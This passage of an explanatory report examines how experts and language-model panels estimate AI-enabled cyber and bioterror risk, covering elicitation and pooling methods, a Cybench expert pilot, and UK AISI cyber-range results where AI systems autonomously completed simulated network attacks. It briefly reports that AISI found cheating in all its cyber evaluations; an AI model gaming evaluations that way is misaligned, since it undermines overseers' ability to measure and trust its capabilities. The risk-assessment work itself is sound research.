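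Results with real forecasters are also mixed. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), a study of forecasts of disease cases and deaths in the United States, the effect of performance weights on death forecasts depended on how the researchers filled in missing answers. With one method, the weights worsened the combined human forecast and improved the combined forecast from computer models, while another method reversed both effects.

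Suitable seed questions are also hard to find for misuse models. An analyst could ask what share of ransomware victims paid last year, but an expert who knows crime statistics well may have no special insight into how a new AI system will change them. SaferAI's simulation in effect gives all experts equal weight, which is a reasonable default given the evidence, unless somebody finds a large set of relevant seed questions.

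### How wording, anchoring and order shift answers

These procedures help little if experts interpret the questions differently. In the reef study, two of the 14 questions turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had checked them all for clarity. Participants also made errors unrelated to their knowledge of the subject. One estimated that divers would count 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey, then realised the mistake after seeing the other answers and changed the number to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. Without the second round, the analyst might have thought the participant really expected a count as high as 60.

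Anchoring is the tendency to give estimates close to a number one has already seen, whether or not it is relevant. To limit it, Hemming and colleagues included past data in a question only if the data were public and people needed them to understand the question. Modellers who want to measure uplift, however, have to tell experts the baseline, such as the 25% in SaferAI's pilot, because otherwise a higher estimate might only mean that the expert started from a different baseline. But experts who see 25% first may give answers too close to it.

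People also anchor on their own earlier answers. The median participant in the reef study changed only three of 13 best guesses after the discussion, which Hemming and colleagues took as a sign of anchoring. If so, a question that is poorly explained at first can distort the final estimates even if the facilitator later explains it better.

This makes the order of questions matter too. Lorenz and Fritz point out that experts can't forget their earlier answers. An expert who is asked about AI systems from weakest to strongest might begin at 27% and add a few points each time. If the order were reversed, the same expert might begin at 65% and work down, giving higher estimates throughout. Asking about each capability level separately would remove this influence, but could produce inconsistent answers, such as a lower risk from a more capable system. Researchers could reverse the order for half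 of the panel to measure the effect, although panels of seven or nine people are too small to measure it well.

### Turning percentiles into a distribution

A Monte Carlo simulation needs a full distribution for each parameter, but an expert usually supplies only two or three points on it. The analyst has to choose a curve that fits those points, and the choice can greatly affect the results.

Righetti's 90% interval for the baseline risk of an epidemic, for example, runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year, which are the 5th and 95th percentiles. In a normal distribution (a bell curve), these percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations below and above the mean, so the mean would be 0.71%, halfway between them, and the standard deviation would be 0.42%. But this distribution also implies a 4.5% chance that the true probability is below zero, which is impossible.

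A lognormal distribution avoids this by applying the bell curve to the logarithm of the value:

median = √(0.02% × 1.4%) ≈ 0.17%

σ = ln(1.4 ÷ 0.02) ÷ (2 × 1.645) ≈ 1.29

mean = median × e^(σ² ÷ 2) ≈ 0.38%

The median is close to Righetti's central figure of 0.15%. The mean is more than twice as high because the curve has a long upper tail. So the same two percentiles from the expert give a mean of 0.71% with one curve and 0.38% with the other.

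If the expert also gives a median, the analyst doesn't need to fit a smooth curve. The simplest method spreads 5% of the probability evenly below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above that. Hanea and colleagues illustrated this method with three people's estimates of a probability. The low, middle and high values were 60%, 70% and 99% for the first person, 38%, 58% and 60% for the second, and 50%, 85% and 90% for the third. Averaging the three distributions gives a median of about 65%, while averaging the three middle values gives 71%.

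This method did only moderately well in Hanea and colleagues' tests. They suspected this was because the analysts treated participants' lower and upper bounds as 5th and 95th percentiles, although nobody had told participants to give those percentiles.

### Pooling several estimates

Besides the mean and the median, analysts can use the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The estimates of 1%, 5% and 30% from the start of this section become odds of 1/99, 5/95 and 30/70. Their product is about 0.000228, and the cube root of that, which is their geometric mean, is about 0.061. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.061 ÷ 1.061, or about 5.8%.

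Changing one estimate at a time shows how the three rules differ.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 5%, 30% | 12% | 5% | 5.8% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 30% | 11.7% | 5% | 1.3% |
| 1%, 5%, 60% | 22% | 5% | 8.5% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest estimate and hardly at all on whether the lowest is 1% or 0.01%. The geometric mean of odds depends on ratios, so one expert who considers the attack almost impossible can pull the result down a long way. The median stays the same when the highest or lowest estimate becomes more extreme. That protects it against mistakes like the 60 starfish, but it also discards the view of an expert who has a good reason to be far from the others.

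The mean can be justified when the aim is to estimate expected damage, because if each of the three experts is equally likely to be right, the chance of the attack succeeding is the mean of their estimates, 12%. The argument is weaker if the experts have different evidence, because the best estimate might then lie outside the range of their answers. For example, two experts who have independently found different reasons to expect an attack might both become more confident if they shared them.

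Hanea and colleagues compared 21 pooling rules on questions with known outcomes. They used 25 published findings from the social and behavioural sciences, which other researchers had tried to replicate, and two sets of forecasts from a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The mean and the median both ranked among the worst rules, but the differences between rules were small. Average squared-error scores, where zero is perfect, ranged only from 0.09 to 0.10 on one of the agency's sets and from 0.06 to 0.08 on the other.

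The best rule was to take the mean and push it towards 0% or 100%, which statisticians call extremising. Risk modellers should be wary of copying this. The version used for the replication questions turns 70% into about 94%, but it would turn 12% into about 0.03%. It worked because the average forecast was already on the right side of 50% for more than 84% of the questions. For a rare attack, almost any sensible estimate is below 50%, and these tests can't show whether it should be 12%, 5% or 0.03%, which is the important question.

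### Pooling before or after multiplying

A risk model with several steps raises another problem. Suppose two experts estimate an attack with two steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average of each column | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Both experts believe that the attack has a 9% chance of success. If the analyst averages their estimates for each step and then multiplies the averages, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, almost three times what either expert believes. The difference comes from the covariance described in the previous section. The expert who gives one step a high probability gives the other a low probability, so the covariance between the two sets of estimates is −0.16, and 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

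Averaging each step first can also make the total too low. If one expert gives 0.9 for both steps and the other gives 0.1 for both, their totals are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging each step first again gives 25%. A panel would produce this pattern if some members generally rated attackers' chances of success high and others generally rated them low.

The geometric mean of odds also gives 0.5 for each step and 25% overall, so it doesn't solve the problem. The geometric mean of the probabilities gives the same answer in either order, but that answer is 9% in both examples, even though in one of them an expert thinks the attack will probably succeed.

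It is usually safer to multiply each expert's step estimates together and then pool the totals, as SaferAI's simulation does. Pooling each step first makes more sense when the experts know about different steps. Suppose a malware analyst has good evidence about step 1 but only a guess about step 2, and a network defender has the reverse. Multiplying within each expert's answers would then combine every good estimate with a guess. The modeler could instead take each step's estimate from the expert who knows it best, provided both pictured the same attack.

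### Panels of language models

Because human panels take months, Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace them. In their Scalable Delphi method, one model plays both the facilitator and five invented specialists, much like SaferAI's simulated experts. The specialists go through the rounds of a Delphi study, and the result is the average of their final estimates. Repeating SaferAI's ransomware survey with GPT-5.1 took about eleven minutes and cost $11.

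For their main test, Lorenz and Fritz needed quantities with known values, so they used AI systems' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks, BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym. They hid one score at a time, gave GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 the remaining scores and descriptions of the systems, and asked the model to estimate the missing one. In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was between 0.87 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. In a later revision, it was between 0.91 and 0.98.

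The models don't appear to have simply remembered the scores. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for Cybench results without showing any other results, errors averaged 19 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 13 for Opus 4.1, compared with about 5 in the main test. The correlation on Cybench was above 0.85 with full information, but near zero when they hid the AI systems' names and descriptions.

On BountyBench, however, which has three types of task, simply guessing the average score of the other systems on the same type gives a correlation of 0.79. The models reached about 0.82 with all names hidden and 0.92 to 0.94 with full information. The benchmark tests also appear to have used only one round of answers, since the number of model calls listed in the revision is too small for a second. If so, the correlations show how good the models' first guesses were and provide no evidence that the Delphi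 rounds improved them.

The comparison with people used the questions from SaferAI's pilot, which two small groups of experts had answered. The two groups' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 differed from the first group by only 5.0 points on average, and therefore from the second by at least 11.6. Opus 4.1 generally gave higher estimates than either group and differed from the first by 12.8 points. Because the groups were small and disagreed strongly, matching one of them doesn't show that a model's estimates are accurate.

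The five invented specialists may also add less variety than five real ones. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced them with five identical superforecaster personas, the estimates moved by only two or three points on average. They concluded that the structure of the procedure matters more than the personas. Another possible explanation is that the same model produces every answer, whatever persona it is given.

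The differences were much larger when the models estimated quantities in SaferAI's ransomware scenario. The next table shows the median estimates for an AI system able to solve the hardest task.

| | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |

Multiplying the values in each column gives about 8,400 attempts a year for GPT-5.1, 12,000 for the human experts and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. The written reasons don't explain the gap between the two models, because both listed the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded criminal market. A risk modeller who used only one of them would not have known that the choice of model could change this part of the result by a factor of almost 19.

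The revised paper also shows how wording can affect an answer. The ransomware survey gave two baseline figures, an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays, then asked for the average ransom without making clear whether to include victims who pay nothing. The human experts counted only paying victims. Four of the five specialists in each model's panel counted all victims and started from about $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every first estimate for the weakest AI system was within 6% of $550,000.

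The second round made the misunderstanding worse for Opus 4.1. The one specialist who had read the question as intended saw that the others had given much lower estimates, described itself as an outlier and cut its own from $575,000 to $275,000. Human experts in a Delphi study can make the same mistake if the feedback contains only numbers and brief arguments, which is one reason the IDEA protocol has people discuss what the question means.

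Lorenz and Fritz say that any reliable method must estimate benchmark scores well, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove the method works for real attacks. The hidden scores were part of a table, and the models could see how similar systems had done. No such table exists for the success of future attacks, which also depends on how criminals and defenders behave. Agreement with human experts is limited evidence too, since the experts may be wrong and the models may have learned from the same reports. Lorenz and Fritz suggest two better tests: exercises with controlled outcomes in which hired attackers test an organisation's defences, and long-term comparisons between estimates and recorded incidents.

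## Does success on a benchmark tell experts anything about real attacks?

To estimate the probability of an attack from a test score, an expert has to judge how closely the test resembles a real attack. In SaferAI's pilot study of March 2025, Murray and colleagues gave two groups of experts the same information about the same five test tasks, and on the hardest task one group's estimates were almost twice as high as the other's. The researchers attribute this to the inference gap, the difference between what a test measures and what people take it to show about real attacks.

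### The pilot of March 2025

The experts in the pilot estimated how likely a cybercrime group using an AI system was to succeed at developing and deploying malicious software, one step of an attack on a large American company. The baseline was 25%.

The experts knew only one thing about the AI system, which was the hardest Cybench puzzle it could solve. Cybench is a collection of 40 puzzles from "capture the flag" contests, in which teams break into small, purpose-built systems to find a hidden piece of text. Each puzzle's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles with times from 7 to 330 minutes, preferring those that involved attack rather than defence and had some connection to malicious software.

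The two-hour workshop took place online. Eleven of the twenty people invited agreed to come, but two couldn't attend and two others left after the first hour. Seven answered every question, and the team excluded two experts' answers after learning that they had misread what they were asked. The published table has answers from seven people for the two easiest tasks and from five for the other three.

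The organisers split the experts into two groups, each with members from the public and private sectors, and separated people who worked for the same organisation. They used a compressed version of the IDEA protocol. For each task, experts had seven and a half minutes to read a summary and write a first estimate, five minutes to discuss the answers within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise. The averages below come from the individual answers in the paper's appendix.

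| Cybench task | Fastest human team | Group A, first → final | Group B, first → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 30% → 28% | 42% → 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 43% → 42% | 27% → 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40% → 39% | 30% → 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 52% → 58% | 34% → 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70% → 72% | 38% → 38% |

Group B's 42% on the easiest task is due to one member's first answer of 75%.

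Murray and colleagues summarised the answers as a 30% to 35% chance of success with the AI systems then available, and 40% to 65% with a system able to solve the hardest Cybench tasks. The lower range refers to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, these systems reliably solved most tasks of up to 32 minutes but very few longer ones. Newer systems have long superseded them, so the 30% to 35% estimate is now only of historical interest.

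The higher range hides a disagreement among the final answers. On the 330-minute task, the five answers were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, with none between 40% and 65%.

### What the two groups believed

Members of Group A argued that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skills, so an AI system that can solve hard technical problems would give them something they lack. They also thought the harder tasks came close to the complications of developing real malware. One member wrote that a system able to solve the 244-minute task seemed much better than the attacker they had been picturing.

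Group B argued that a contest puzzle is an isolated problem, while a real operation involves many connected ones, so solving one may leave the criminals stuck on the rest. Its members added that few people know how to use a language model effectively as part of a larger set of tools. One said they couldn't have finished the 244-minute task in four hours, but still raised the criminals' chance by only eight percentage points because building such tools is hard.

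The arguments are compatible in principle, because they depend on what limits the criminals. In a simplified version of the step, the criminals have to solve a technical problem and then make everything work together without being caught. If they succeed at each part 50% of the time, the baseline is 25%, and an AI system that always solves the technical problem doubles it to 50%. But if they already solve the technical problem 90% of the time and manage the rest only 28% of the time, the baseline is also about 25%, and the same AI system raises it to 28%. The experts knew the 25% baseline but not the success rate for each part, so each expert had to guess.

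Members of Group A shared some of Group B's doubts. One called the 42-minute task a "toy" example and expected the AI system to be less useful on real software and no help in avoiding detection. This expert still gave the task a final estimate of 45%, compared with 27% and 28% in Group B. The groups agreed that puzzles are simpler than real attacks, but disagreed about how much to discount success on the puzzles.

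On the 244-minute task, the final estimates were 60%, 55% and 60% in Group A and 33% and 33% in Group B. The average was 48%, which no expert gave as an estimate, and it depends on how many experts from each group happened to take part. With two experts at Group A's average and three at Group B's, it would have been 43%.

This difference also affects the model's estimate of total risk. If nothing else changes, raising this step from 25% to Group A's average of 58% increases the total risk by 133%, while raising it to Group B's 33% increases the total by 32%. Group A therefore sees about four times as much marginal risk as Group B from the same AI system with the same score.

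### Did the discussions cause the split?

The groups talked separately, so the members of each could have persuaded one another. Murray and colleagues say that each group converged on its own arguments during the workshop. If the discussions caused the split, the groups' first estimates should have been closer together than their final ones.

On the 244-minute task, the gap between the group averages grew from 18 points before the discussion to 25 after it. Most of the increase came from one member of Group A, who moved from 40% to 55% after seeing colleagues' answers of 55% and 60%. On the 330-minute task, the gap was already about 32 points before the discussion and grew by only one point. On the 42-minute and 123-minute tasks, it shrank slightly.

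The discussions may have mattered more than this suggests, because the experts' first estimates were not independent after the first task. By the time they reached the 330-minute task, they had already discussed the same question four times. One member of Group B explained their first estimate for that task, 37%, by referring to the earlier discussion, which had convinced them to give more weight to a task's resemblance to a real network and less to its difficulty.

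Only the first estimates for the 7-minute task came before any discussion, and that task was so easy that almost everyone stayed near the baseline. The next best evidence is the first estimates for the 42-minute task, which came after a single five-minute conversation. All four members of Group A gave estimates between 35% and 55%, while all three in Group B gave estimates between 25% and 30%. If the organisers had assigned these seven people to groups at random and the conversation had not affected their answers, the chance of the three lowest estimates all being in Group B would have been 1 in 35.

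This weakly suggests that the first conversation mattered, perhaps because Group B had just watched one member cut an estimate from 75% to 30%. But the organisers didn't assign people at random, and unlikely patterns are easy to find in data one has already seen. A future study could easily test this by collecting every expert's first estimate for every task before the experts talk to each other.

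### What the experts thought the question meant

Some of the disagreement may have come from different assumptions about the scenario rather than from benchmarks. During the workshop, experts asked how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had to complete the step and how good the average group was at using language models. An expert who imagined a well-defended company and a one-week deadline would reasonably give a lower estimate than one who imagined a careless company and no deadline.

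They also wondered whether an AI system counts as able to solve a task if it solves it once or only if it does so every time, and whether it must succeed on the first attempt or can take several. A system that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten, so experts could disagree about whether it can solve the task. The distinction matters more in a real attack, because a failed attempt on a puzzle has no consequences, while a failed attempt on a company's network may alert its security staff. Murray and colleagues noticed that experts made slightly different assumptions on these points.

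The experts also questioned using time as the measure of a task's difficulty. A task may take a long time because it is tedious or depends on a small piece of specialised knowledge, and solving such a task doesn't show much general ability. One expert in Group A thought the 123-minute task needed less creativity than the 42-minute one and lowered their estimate from 45% to 40%.

Some participants reported a bias toward raising their estimate with each harder task. One expert, for example, wrote of deciding to "grade it a bit higher" than the previous task. The bias wasn't overwhelming, since Group A's average dropped from the 42-minute task to the 123-minute task, but it may have inflated the estimates for the two hardest tasks. It is a poor explanation for the gap between the groups, because both saw the tasks in the same order.

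### What happened to the benchmark

In 2025, a system that could solve all of Cybench was hypothetical. According to AI World, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 later solved about 100% of the tasks given repeated attempts, and its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, did so on the first attempt. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark useful for tracking progress.

This causes a problem for any risk estimate tied to Cybench. The pilot's results form a curve that ends at the hardest of the five tasks, where the average estimate is 58%. Every system that solves all five gets that same estimate, even if it is much more capable than earlier systems that also solved them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the same problem in comparisons between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Scores on many of the benchmarks used to compare them were close to the maximum, which hid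 that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks.

Scores below the maximum are also hard to interpret, because a modeller has to convert each one into an estimate of the hardest task the system can solve. In SaferAI's larger cyber study, Barrett and colleagues counted the best published result of October 2025 as 20 of 42 tasks. They assumed that the system could solve the easiest 48% of tasks, those the fastest human team had finished in under about 21 minutes. Yet in the pilot, the much older o1 was credited with reliably solving most tasks of up to 32 minutes. The newer system was surely not worse, so the difference must come from the tests and the conversion method.

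Old test tasks can also overstate a new system's ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and using software flaws. A secondary account, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the same system a score of 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the system may have seen the old ones in its training data, in which case the 100% partly measured memory. Such memory would help a criminal attack a company that hasn't fixed old flaws, but not find new ones.

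Cheating can also distort the scores. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. If an AI system finds an answer without doing the task as intended, its score may be a poor measure of the skill the designers wanted to test, although finding shortcuts can also be useful to an attacker.

The time people take to solve a task is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an AI system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people finish quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The scores also depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI limited each task to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a language model reads and writes,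 because without a limit the newest systems succeeded too often for AISI to calculate the length of task they could handle.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A more direct way to test Group B's argument is to have an AI system attack a whole simulated network, called a cyber range. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI had begun building ranges because contest puzzles lacked realism and complexity and poorly represented defenders who monitor their systems. The needs of risk modelling also helped inspire the ranges.

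AISI's first widely reported result came in April 2026, on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A second range, Cooling Tower, involves industrial equipment, and a third, Zero Energy, has much stronger security.

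| Test | AI system | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
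| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The earlier results support Group B's view of puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 could solve nearly all of Cybench, but it completed an average of only 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, whose network AISI describes as weakly defended. Success at the puzzles didn't guarantee success at the connected operation.

AISI's tests of open-weight systems, which anyone can download and run, also suggest that two systems with similar scores on isolated tasks can differ considerably in a longer attack. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on 70 separate cyber tasks but did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 in The Last Ones. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer scenarios. It also can't tell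 whether a system fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, though Group B would say that puzzles don't reveal the second problem.

Zero Energy is harder for Group B to explain. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI built it without deliberately leaving a way in and had predicted that no system released in 2026 would solve it, but two did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that an unrelated technical fault ended the only run GPT-6 Astra didn't finish.

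The systems received only an objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools. This resembles the messy work Group B had in mind much more than solving a contest puzzle does. It also weakens the group's argument that using a language model well is a rare skill, since a system that works alone for hours needs less skill from its user. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so computing costs would hardly stop a criminal group from trying.

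Group B seems to have been right that puzzle scores are a poor guide to longer attacks, but its expectation that AI would remain little help with those attacks looks much more doubtful. Group A may have made the better forecast from incomplete reasoning. AI systems have improved at puzzles and at long operations over the same period, so a high puzzle score often came with wider abilities that the puzzles didn't measure. Puzzle scores mislead when these abilities don't improve together, as with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

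### What the ranges leave out

The ranges still differ from a real attack, mostly in ways that make them easier. They begin after the attacker has gained access to the network, which a risk model treats as a separate step. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders or defensive software, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty for the AI system. AISI said in April that it therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

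Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. Help Net Security lists other limitations that AISI acknowledged:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that public versions of the AI systems have, and one of the network's own security features.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or outdated equipment, and its software lacked the latest security updates.
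- An error in the configuration gave the AI systems more access at the start than AISI had intended.
- The goal was narrow, namely to obtain one administrator credential.

Some of these affect a risk model less than others. The pilot also assumed that criminals could use the AI system freely, so switching off the safeguards makes the comparison with the experts' estimates fairer. The lack of defenders matters much more. The median run took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to notice the attack.

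Results from Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, suggest that detection may remain an obstacle. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the system scored 100% on separate tasks in two categories, simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws. It scored 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, so the word evidently covers networks of very different strength. A risk modeller therefore can't treat "succeeds against hardened networks" as a single fact about GPT-6 Astra.

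A simulated network can also be harder to attack than a real one. Peter Haigh, a technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against reading the Zero Energy results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said the range may be more secure than many networks in use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest systems could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. A risk model needs an estimate of that share among the companies criminals actually target, and tests on a range cannot provide one.

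These completion rates can't simply replace the experts' estimates in the pilot, because uplift is the difference between what attackers achieve with AI and without it. AISI hasn't published how often a typical criminal group would complete The Last Ones or Zero Energy without AI. A system that succeeds 60% of the time would add much more risk if that group's unaided success rate were 2% than if it were 50%, in which case the system would mainly save labour. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours, but Group A's argument was that many criminals are not experts.

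### Measuring the help directly

Murray and colleagues concluded in 2025 that building more contest puzzles would not narrow the inference gap. They recommended tests that are more direct proxies for the real risk, above all uplift studies. Researchers have run a laboratory uplift trial in biology, but uplift studies are scarce in cybersecurity. AISI did not measure how much the systems in its Zero Energy test could help a human attacker.

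*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment of this type for defenders. Participants try to repair flaws in software taken from real projects, without knowing the kind of flaw or where it is. Each person works on two problems with a language model and two without, and across the group every problem appears in both conditions. They have up to 30 minutes per problem. Everyone may search the web, so the comparison should show what the language model adds to the help people already have.

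The same design could test the disagreement in the pilot. Researchers could give people with roughly the skills of an ordinary criminal group a safe, simulated version of the malicious software step, and compare their success with and without an AI system. If the weaker participants gained most, Group A's argument would look stronger. If participants solved the technical problems but still failed to make everything work together, Group B's argument would look stronger. But the participants would be volunteers working for a few hours in a simulation, while real criminals have weeks to work, have money at stake and risk arrest.

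Murray and colleagues also suggest combining tests whose weaknesses are independent, so that one makes up for what another misses. The weaknesses of puzzles and ranges are only partly independent. Ranges test long operations and puzzles don't, but neither has usually included a human defender, so good results on both could be misleading for the same reason. Work with real organisations would add more. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of using AI in cyber defence, points out that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real use, and that a high benchmark score does not necessarily carry over to it.

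AI systems that can attack a network alone make the measurement harder. A trial that compares people with and without AI shows how much the system improves an attacker's chance of success. It can't show how many people will attempt attacks only because the system does most of the work, or how many attacks one group will run at the same time. The number of attackers and the number of attempts are separate parameters, and neither Cybench nor a cyber range measures them directly.

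## Where do experts disagree about AI-assisted bioterrorism?

Most experts think a human-caused epidemic is unlikely in any given year, but their estimates can differ by a factor of 200 or more. The main cruxes are whether an AI system can teach laboratory skill through text, whether more people would attempt an attack if it became easier, and whether a suitable pathogen design already exists. Tests of AI systems provide some evidence about laboratory skill, but very little about what attackers want or which pathogens would spread.

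Most of the published estimates come from two related projects. Righetti's report for GovAI divides the threat into steps and multiplies the estimates for each step. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the total risk directly. Righetti worked on both projects and used some of the survey's answers in his model, so the two projects' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

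### Righetti's six parameters

The model covers epidemics that one to five people start on purpose without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose small groups partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to make a difference. He leaves out states, larger organisations and other kinds of biological weapon, so he regards the result as closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from AI than to the total.

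The model multiplies six parameters:

expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

"People" means everyone who could afford the equipment. Laboratory success is the share of them who could produce a known virus in good conditions with nobody trying to stop them. Operational success is the share of those who would also overcome obstacles outside the laboratory, such as police detection. The attempt rate is the share of those who would make a serious attempt in a given year. The last two parameters are the chance that a release causes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

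The AI scenario assumes that future systems have passed two tests and that nobody has added new safeguards. In a controlled trial, AI help raises science graduates' success rate on a set laboratory task by ten percentage points. In a separate exercise, judges rate graduates' AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory.

The table shows Righetti's central values, with an arrow where the AI scenario changes them.

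| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million capable people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance of an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

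Simulations with these values and their ranges give the baseline risk quoted earlier, 0.15% a year with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. In the AI scenario the risk is 1.05%, with an interval from 0.15% to 12.75%. Much of the uncertainty, such as how many people want to cause an epidemic, affects both estimates in the same way, so the overlap between the intervals doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. For example, somebody who believes the baseline is 1.4% should expect the risk with AI to be much higher than 1.05%.

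### Reworking the central values

Readers can check these results by multiplying the central values. For biology PhDs at baseline, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives 20,100 capable people. At 0.3 attempts per million people per year, the expected number of attacks is 0.006 a year, or a 0.6% chance of one. The same calculation for the other groups gives the table below.

| Chance of an attack per year | Baseline | With AI |
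|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.60% | 1.21% |
| Science graduates | 0.16% | 3.43% |
| Other people | 0.05% | 1.04% |
| Total | 0.81% | 5.68% |
| Total × 20% chance of an epidemic | 0.16% | 1.14% |

The results are close to the published 0.15% and 1.05%, but only if operational success means the share of people who are not caught or stopped. Righetti's summary tables label the values used here, 67% and 26%, as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", while a more detailed table labels them as a success rate. If they were the shares caught, there would be about 306,000 capable people today instead of his 89,000, and the risk in the AI scenario would be 2.7% a year. The baseline risk would barely change, at 0.18%, so checking only that figure would not reveal the problem.

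The value for graduates and other people also varies within the report. It is 26% in most tables and 33% in the executive summary, and an upward adjustment to 50% appears in the text. The AI scenario gives 1.4% a year with the 33% value and 2.0% with the 50% value. These differences are small compared with the published interval, but the "about 1%" figure depends on which table is used.

The scenario includes AI help with planning, but Righetti keeps the chance of operational success the same because he assumes that two effects roughly cancel. AI makes the obstacles outside the laboratory easier to overcome, but it also helps less capable people pass the laboratory stage who would otherwise have failed it. If AI instead doubled the chance of operational success for graduates and other people to 52%, the risk would be about 2%.

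Biology PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model but account for about 74% of the baseline risk, because they are more skilled and he assumes they are more likely to try. In the AI scenario their share of the risk falls to 21%, and graduates account for 60%. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups he assumes are less likely to try.

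The published death estimates are harder to reproduce. Multiplying the central values gives about 4,000 deaths a year at baseline and 28,000 with AI, while Righetti reports 2,000 and 14,000. He calls these expected deaths, but the baseline figure is the median of his simulations, and the AI figure appears to be a median too. An expected value is a mean, and a lognormal distribution with his 90% interval for baseline deaths, 146 to 35,000, has a mean of about 9,000. He values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, which would be considerably larger if he used means.

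### What the reviewers thought

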